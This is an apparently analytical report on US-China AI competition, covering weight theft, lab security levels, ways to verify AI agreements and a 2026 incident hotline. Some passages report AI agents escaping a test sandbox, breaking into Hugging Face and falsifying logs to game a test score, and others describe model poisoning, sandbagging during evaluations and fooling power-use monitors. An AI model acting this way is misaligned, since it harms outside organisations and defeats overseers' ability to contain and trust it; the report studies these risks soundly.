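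This argument depends on China being able to keep improving the model on its own. A rival that advances only by copying has nothing new to copy when the leader stops. Mahmood writes that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models independently. If he is right, an American pause would slow China too, and the United States would have less to fear from pausing than he suggests.

Leaks also reduce what a country can gain by cheating on an agreement. In the earlier calculation about detection delay, a cheater gained 5 a month until its rival responded, and the agreement could survive a delay of up to six months. If leaks let the rival share the benefits so that the cheater gains only 4, the longest tolerable delay rises to ten months. Delaney similarly argues that China has less reason to attack American laboratories if it expects to stay close by stealing American model weights.

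But Washington would not know whether that was happening. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Suppose American analysts think China is eight months behind but see a one in five chance that it has secretly copied the best American model. The expected gap is then 6.4 months, which is a poor basis for planning because the real gap is either eight months or close to nothing. CAISI's tests of published Chinese models would not reveal the stolen copy. An anxious government could prepare for the worst case, as Loper did in 1950.

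An intruder might change a model rather than copy it. Mahmood cites an experiment in which about 250 corrupted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, and the number needed did not grow with the model's size. Mahmood fears a much more ambitious attack that would leave a model secretly working for China inside the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that any state has done this to a leading model, but a senior Pentagon official has named model poisoning among the concerns that have slowed the department's adoption of AI.

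China also has reason to worry about tampering with its models. According to Mahmood, a Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 at almost no cost. Delaney notes that even a convincing false claim of tampering could make a state distrust its own models.

That distrust could help keep the peace, since a general who doubts his AI system is less likely to base a surprise attack on its advice. But it could also make accidents more dangerous. If a large training run fails because of a faulty update, the company may suspect sabotage, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. The break-ins by American companies' own AI agents in 2026 add another possible explanation for strange activity on a network, which makes blame even harder to assign.

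Leaks also have a calming effect only if both sides leak. Suppose China can detect American cheating within a month, because American companies are easy to spy on, but the United States needs seven months to detect Chinese cheating. The agreement would then deter the United States from cheating but not China, since the original example requires detection within six months. American officials who understood this would have little reason to sign.

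The imbalance in what American and Chinese AI companies disclose may be growing. American companies publicly described several serious AI incidents in the summer of 2026. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said that future findings would go to state databases.

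Washington may also learn less in future from open-weight models, which have given it its best view of Chinese AI. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before release. Reducing these abilities is a reasonable precaution against criminals, but an American test of the released version would probably understate what the developer could do in private. The Chinese commerce ministry has also proposed limits on exporting dangerous AI tools, and "world-leading" models could face restrictions on overseas deployment.

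### Should laboratories stop short of the highest level?

Delaney lists policies for someone who prefers MAIM, the threat to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, to an unrestrained American race. One is not to pursue SL5 security. He presents this as following from that preference and does not endorse it himself.

There are two arguments that weak security at AI companies helps stability. Rivals could see more of what a laboratory was doing, so they would be less likely to imagine a secret breakout. Cyberattacks would also remain effective, so a frightened rival would have an alternative to missiles. The second argument is stronger, because if a government is determined to stop a project, everyone is better off if it can damage files instead of bombing a building.

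The proposal would not change what companies should do next. If most are between SL2 and SL3, even people who want to stop at SL4 should want them to improve, because their current security leaves them vulnerable to criminals and terrorists as well as to China. But some of the work for SL5 could take years, so companies and governments have to decide well before the companies reach SL4 whether to begin it.

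The main problem is that a laboratory cannot control what spies do once inside, or which states they work for. The access that lets Beijing check on a model may also let it steal or alter the weights. A laboratory at SL4 would be exposed to top-priority operations by any of the most capable states, including Russia.

A company could try to let rivals observe its progress without letting them steal its model, by guarding its weights more closely than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose SL4 for weights and only SL2 for methods if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Rivals would then hear about its progress through gossip and careless talk. But they would also learn methods that could let them do much more with their own chips, and gossip is an unreliable way to learn that a company is not attempting a breakout.

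A country that watches a rival through weak security can also lose its view overnight. Suppose Chinese intelligence has watched an American laboratory for two years and depends on what it sees there. The company then fixes the weakness, perhaps without knowing that anyone was using it. Beijing could take the sudden loss of access as a sign of preparation for a breakout. American officials could not reassure Beijing, because they would not know what it had lost.

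For the arrangement to be fair, China would also have to leave its own laboratories open to American spies, and nothing suggests that it would. An American president could hardly announce that the country's most valuable technology would stay within reach of Chinese spies in the unspoken hope that China would do the same.

### Strong security with deliberate disclosure

The alternative is to protect the weights and methods as well as possible and show the rival selected facts. Outside evaluators could test a company's best unreleased model on the company's own computers. They could then report the model's scores, how many chips the company was using and how much of its research was done by AI systems without human direction. Beijing would learn how close the company was to fully automated research without getting a copy of the model. New START's inspectors similarly counted warheads under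 covers.

Strong security would also make promises about AI more meaningful. If the United States agrees to limit how a powerful model is used, the limit covers only the copies that Americans control, not any that may have been stolen. Good security might also make a company more willing to admit inspectors, because it would have less reason to fear that they would steal its secrets.

Disclosure would still have drawbacks. A rival that saw a high score on a test of automated research would learn that the approach works, and might spend more on it. Companies would also object to revealing plans that their competitors at home could use. These drawbacks seem less serious than losing the weights, but because of them, the evaluators should report only what the other government needs to know.

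The order of the steps also matters. If American companies tightened their security first and Washington offered disclosure a year later, China would see less of the American programme during that year and become more suspicious. It would be safer to announce the security improvements in advance and start disclosure before spies lose their access. Beijing would still have to believe what was disclosed, and a company that can keep spies out can also hide a model better than any it has revealed.

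## Could limits on AI be verified as limits on nuclear weapons were?

Verification means using agreed procedures to check that another party is keeping a commitment. It could give Beijing and Washington grounds to believe what each other's companies disclose. Rivals seldom agree on such procedures, but the nuclear treaties show that they can.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see other things, which their own government could use to win a war or a race. They note that two rivals that both arm often end up roughly where they started, only poorer, so both should prefer a deal to hold back. Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation for why they don't make one, but it is incomplete, because a state can calm that fear by letting inspectors in, and inspectors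 cost very little compared with an arms race.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. A thorough search would have shown inspectors how to reach him. The United States was encouraging plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and invaded in 2003.

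In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Leaving out discounting, the tempted state keeps to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a month of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if the work fails that month. S is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.2, the rival needs only a 6 per cent chance of detecting the work each month to deter cheating if λ is 10 per cent. If λ is 20 per cent, it needs a 25 per cent chance, so monitoring has to be closer when a cheater can succeed faster.

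Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

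The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one monitored Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

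Such a sensor would be harder to build for AI. In a missile factory, most of the secrets were separate from what the inspectors wanted to count. An inspector who reads an AI company's training code learns its methods, just as a spy would, and keeps that knowledge after he leaves. Inspection also produces a list of data centres, which a government could use to plan sabotage.

### Six kinds of check

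Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three example goals for verification: finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a test result comes from the right model. Interviews and whistleblowers can help with all three. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and that any cheater would be a well-resourced state.

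| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How many declared chips there are, and that they stay put | Where the data centres are | Inspectors could start now; chips that securely report their location need more work |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether a known site is probably training models | Layout, power use and level of activity | Visits and cameras are ready; sensors are at the laboratory stage |
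| Checking declared training runs | That a run used the code, data and computing power declared | Nearly everything, unless the check runs on computers both sides trust | Years of development |
| Hardware that enforces rules | That a chip kept to an agreed rule | As little as a yes or no | Designs and some components |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Anything that staff say | Ready, but of uncertain value |
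| Tests of capability | What a particular model can do | Scores, and possibly the weights if security is poor | Ready for published models, immature for secret ones |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they discuss need years of research, but that greater access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can count the chips in a data centre doesn't need technology that tracks their location. Such access could allow verification to begin sooner, but it worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

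### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because several small sites can train a model together and only a few companies make the chips. In the simplest version, each country declares its chips, foreign inspectors count them, and cameras make sure none leave.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

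*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks could be in place in about a year, and American officials, exporters or accredited auditors would carry them out. They are meant to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor an international agreement. Such an agreement would also have to cover the chips China makes for itself, so Beijing would need to open its factories to inspection.

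Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but their conclusion is inconvenient for anyone who wants a treaty.

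### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use would reveal this if a state was trying to disguise the activity. Bench tests in 2026 gave more encouraging results.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering users' requests or standing idle, and fitted software to flag anything that looked different. Although the software was fitted without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When training alternated with permitted work, the software caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false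 alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large hidden run should produce. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

The greater weakness is the recording of permitted work, which has to come from the operator's own chips. In one of Kimpson's tests, slipping 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute calibration recording made the monitor miss one kind of hidden run, and nothing showed that it had failed. An inspector would therefore have to control the software during the recording, which means more access. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it. He reports that in two other tests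 from 2026, software trained on examples of both permitted work and training identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. It caught less than half of the hidden training when certain disguises were used, although an extra check in one of the tests brought the share back to at least 98 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart particularly like a cruder method, restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when training a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check at a similar bottleneck, using a device to fingerprint all traffic between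 a data centre and the outside world.

These methods are better at limiting training than at limiting automated research, which may look like ordinary customer use to current sensors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing the work that chips do, but warns that users or AI systems might disguise forbidden research as permitted work. Checks on monitored chips also cannot detect research in a secret data centre.

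### Checking a declared run

A company could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, and declare the data and computing power it used. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next and see whether they got the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of exposing at least one of them.

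The company might still have done a second run that it never declared. To check for this, inspectors would try to account for all the time that the chips were available. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 10.8 million could still be enough to train a serious model. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they allow about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times what Epoch thinks DeepSeek used to train R1.

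Repeating part of a run requires the weights, data and code. Neither country would hand these to the other, so the run would have to be repeated on computers that both trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. Cryptographic proofs could in theory show that a company had done a computation correctly without revealing its contents, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes them as still extremely expensive for AI.

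### Chips that keep the rules themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would inspect everything going in and out. The processor could confirm that a model had used less than an agreed number of operations without revealing the exact number, or that a test result came from a particular model. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the chip.

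The second processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit. It might need a software update every three months to keep working, and several governments might have to approve each update. Anyone could examine its design. The processor is the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the missile factory gate, because it could report compliance and little else.

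Petrie and colleagues expect that a version secure against hostile states could take several years. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Nvidia already sells chips with some of the necessary security features, but these were built to protect customers' data and may not withstand a government with the chip in its laboratory. China would have to be sure that a chip designed in California contained no hidden way in, and the United States would need the same assurance about Chinese chips. Even a perfect device couldn't show what people did with the results, because a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

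Enforcement also gives someone the power to switch off another country's AI industry. If chips needed updates approved by both Washington and Beijing to keep running, either government could refuse one during a trade dispute, and the other's chips would eventually stop. Devices that only report what happened avoid this danger and seem a much more likely place to start.

### People and tests

A secret training run needs people to build the site, install the chips and write the code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as the simplest methods to set up. They can't say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

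If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. So if AI systems take over much of the research, a secret project will need fewer people and have fewer potential whistleblowers. These figures hold only if people decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where reporting to foreigners could mean prison. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet well over a decade passed before a defector revealed its size.

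CAISI can test the capabilities of a Chinese model with published weights as thoroughly as it likes, but testers of a secret model first need to know that they have the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, then checking that the same weights are in use outside the test. But a company could train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks when it is being examined, and Petrie and colleagues call detecting this a very difficult open problem. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, but a government trying to reassure a rival would be offering low scores.

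Baker and colleagues answer these weaknesses by combining methods. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work without the others: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure power and other signals, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 94 per cent chance, provided they failed independently of one another. Countries will probably be able to evade the chip and sensor layers until much more research has been done.

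### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan to use these methods came from the research institute MIRI, which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's techniques. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft of the agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

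The draft sets these limits:

- a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations
- no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites
- restrictions on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the maximum computation permitted. Sixteen chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one, so a single unmonitored group of that size could do little harm.

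Governments would look for existing chips using compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity data, espionage and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, though better hardware might later allow them to visit less often. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research limits. Each government could run its own checks, so neither would depend entirely on an international body.

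Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead. The draft also allows the coalition to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. This brings back the threat of sabotage, though for violations the parties had defined in advance.

### How small could a secret run be?

Suppose a government wants to do a secret training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as large as R1's. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is

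5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they need about 200 megawatts.

Now suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the same result takes a ninth of the operations, so the government needs only about 16,000 chips and 23 megawatts.

| Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Now, 100-day run | 145,000 | 200 MW |
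| Two years later, efficiency doubles each year | 36,000 | 51 MW |
| Two years later, efficiency triples each year | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| The same, but the run takes 300 days | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a site that uses at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide it. The site is recognisable by its cooling equipment. It needs rows of large cooling towers but can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like what sits on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits entirely in a shipping container.

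The 145,000-chip project should therefore be hard to hide, and the 16,000-chip one is still above the satellite limit. But if the government could train one model across several sites, it could divide the 16,000 chips among 16 sites that each use 1.4 megawatts. It could also spread them over 1,000 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient now, and the pace of improvement matters about as much as the algorithms do.

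The assumed rate of algorithmic progress has the largest effect over time. Tripling each year is close to the average from 2012 to 2023, but an agreement might slow progress by restricting research, and a secret team would have to make further advances largely alone. Making the run three times as long would save as many chips as another year of progress, and more efficient chips would reduce the power needed. But the calculation covers only the final run. A real project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, and possibly for large numbers of AI researchers, so the total could be several times higher.

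Satellites are probably not the best way to catch such a project. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million or so chips might be unaccounted for. The project's 16,000 would be less than 2 per cent of those, so a government could assemble them without smuggling any more. Good records of who owns which chips would reduce that stock before the project began. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a country which actively hid a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

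An agreement would therefore be easiest to verify soon after it was signed. Every year after that, it would need lower limits or better detection. Lower limits would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. If governments wait several years to negotiate, they will have to look for much smaller projects among many more chips.

### Plutonium and chips

Advanced chips resemble fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, because both are hard to make. New chips could even be easier to control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one makes nearly all of the chips themselves, and three supply the specialised memory. But a given number of chips, unlike a given amount of plutonium, becomes three times as useful every year. A developer can also train a forbidden model on a chip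 and use the same chip to serve customers a month later, leaving no trace on it for an inspector to find.

Warheads are much easier to limit than model weights. Each warhead contains scarce material, so destroying one leaves a country with one fewer. A country could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. Inspectors can't count hidden copies, but they can count the chips needed to run them. They must also find a secret training run before it ends, because afterwards the weights may already have been moved elsewhere. A missile silo can still be dismantled if inspectors find it late.

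The arms that SALT I limited had no civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma states face when a technology has both military and civilian uses: they want to restrict the military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Aircraft between the world wars are a closer precedent for AI than missiles, because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman found that governments thought only intrusive inspections could verify a limit on aircraft. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers limited large warships instead, because spies could see them being built.

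AI has one advantage over military aviation, which is that most large data centres belong to civilian companies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where there are few military secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants and much less monitoring of military bases. A similar deal on AI would leave out military data centres, so it would need a reliable count of the chips inside them.

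Breakout could also be much faster than the roughly 18 months it took to build a new Soviet missile site. A country with a million monitored chips could expel the inspectors and, if all the chips worked together efficiently, finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about two weeks. The expulsion would at least be an unmistakable warning. Slow connections between groups of chips would give the other side more time, because the cheater would first have to rewire its data centres. Negotiators might find it easier to lengthen breakout this way than to shorten how long governments take to respond.

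### Would Beijing cheat?

American sceptics object that Beijing would sign an agreement and then break it while the United States complied. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons. Chinese companies have already obtained restricted chips. China also has few equivalents of the courts and journalists that might expose an American violation.

The best reply is that verification exists for rivals who might cheat. Without an agreement, China can build whatever it likes and need not show anyone. Under an agreement with good monitoring, the United States would know more about China's work and could resume its own if it found a violation. But this reply is weaker if the United States has dismantled its training sites or lost its researchers, so it would want to keep the ability to restart.

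A small amount of cheating might also gain little. Under MIRI's draft, people could go on using existing models, so a secret project that only matched one would not put its owner ahead. Suppose the best existing model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Two years later, a run equivalent to ten times as many operations would need about 160,000 chips even if efficiency had tripled each year, and that many chips would again be hard to hide. But a secret team that found a far better algorithm could get ahead with far fewer chips.

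Petrie and colleagues refer to a simple model in which an agreement is stable if detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less, an uncoordinated race has at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and victory is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance. These thresholds are consistent if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, because cheating is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the existing balance, and a state would hardly gain by it. A government that thought victory was worth ten times as much as the existing balance would cheat even with a much lower chance of winning.

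China would have the same worry about the United States, which has roughly five times as much high-end computing power. If each country hid the same share of its chips, the United States would be hiding about five times as many.

### Is it a trap?

Chinese officials describe American technology restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back. A proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead can look like the same policy, with added inspectors who could collect secrets and list targets. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The same study argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable.

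How fair a limit would be to China depends on what it restricts. A limit on the number of chips each country owns could make the American advantage permanent. An equal limit on the size of training runs would hurt the United States more, since extra chips would no longer produce a better model. The United States could still use those chips to run more copies of its existing models, so China would probably want some relief from export controls in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax its broad bans on chip exports if it could verify how buyers used the chips. Inspection would then give China a way to get more computing power.

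Even under equal limits, inspections would carry different risks for China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman argue that a more secretive state has more to lose from the same inspection, because the inspector may learn things about its government that would already be public in an open country. American companies, meanwhile, have more valuable technical secrets to protect. Neutral inspectors might help both sides, but the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gives Beijing good reason to doubt that inspectors would stay neutral.

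More intrusive inspection would reduce American fears of cheating but increase Chinese fears of a trap. A small trial could show how far better instruments would ease that conflict. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a few prototype chips would be enough for internationally verifiable tests of models. Each country could bring an older model to a jointly guarded room, let the other country test it, and then try to steal the other country's weights. If either succeeded, both would learn that the equipment was not ready, without losing anything important.

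## What have Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to have an incident channel through which each can warn the other about serious AI incidents. They have said little in public about how the channel will work. Both steps are more modest than the checks described above, none of which the two countries have agreed to.

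### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Neither had to give up much, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and neither could check what the other did. But the commitment showed that they could agree on how to describe one danger from AI.

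The White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 does not mention AI. However, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed AI regulation there and agreed to start talks between their governments. These would be the first on AI since Trump returned to office. A commentary from Fudan University credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Liu compared the American and Chinese accounts of the summit and called its result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

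### Two accounts of the September agreement

American and Chinese trade officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit, and discussed AI alongside tariffs. Trump did not sound eager for an agreement. He wrote in a post, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

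*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the leaders finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, and China published its version the next day. The two texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next session.

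| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants to call all AI "super intelligence" (SI). The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", and China still writes "AI". The difference could cause trouble because an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could cite the usual, narrower meaning of "superintelligence" and argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an SI incident.

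The Chinese government has been clearer about who is in charge of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, which Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead. The ministry counted the September discussion as the first session, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cited the American administration as saying the first talks would take place in November.

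### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in remarks prepared for a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

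A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He also asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

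*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a more substantial result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and BigGo Finance does not explain what the guardrails are. It is safer to treat the agreement as unconfirmed until one of the governments publishes the guardrails.

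It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Jornal do Comércio expected Trump and Xi to discuss the channel's details in Shenzhen (*Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano*, 2026), but Xinhua mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have decided to count the leaders' own conversation as the November round. Nothing on the public record shows that anyone has finished designing the channel or has tested it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

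### When an accident looks like an attack

The case for an incident channel became much stronger in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when agents it believed were isolated escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, which tests AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

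The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April.

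Suppose the next agents to escape break into a Chinese power company's network to get a better test score. Hardly anyone would guess that motive. The company's security staff would see hundreds of skilled intruders working at once from rented American servers, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and altering the logs. This would be consistent with an American intelligence operation, since government hackers also rent servers and cover their tracks. If investigators traced the servers to an AI company that works for the Pentagon, an attack would seem even more likely.

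Beijing might then ask Washington about it, and Washington might truthfully reply that it knew nothing. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A prompt warning could help a good deal, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that, on the technical evidence alone, Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. It thinks Washington would send a warning before anyone complained in half of all accidents, but in only 5 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls to

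(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

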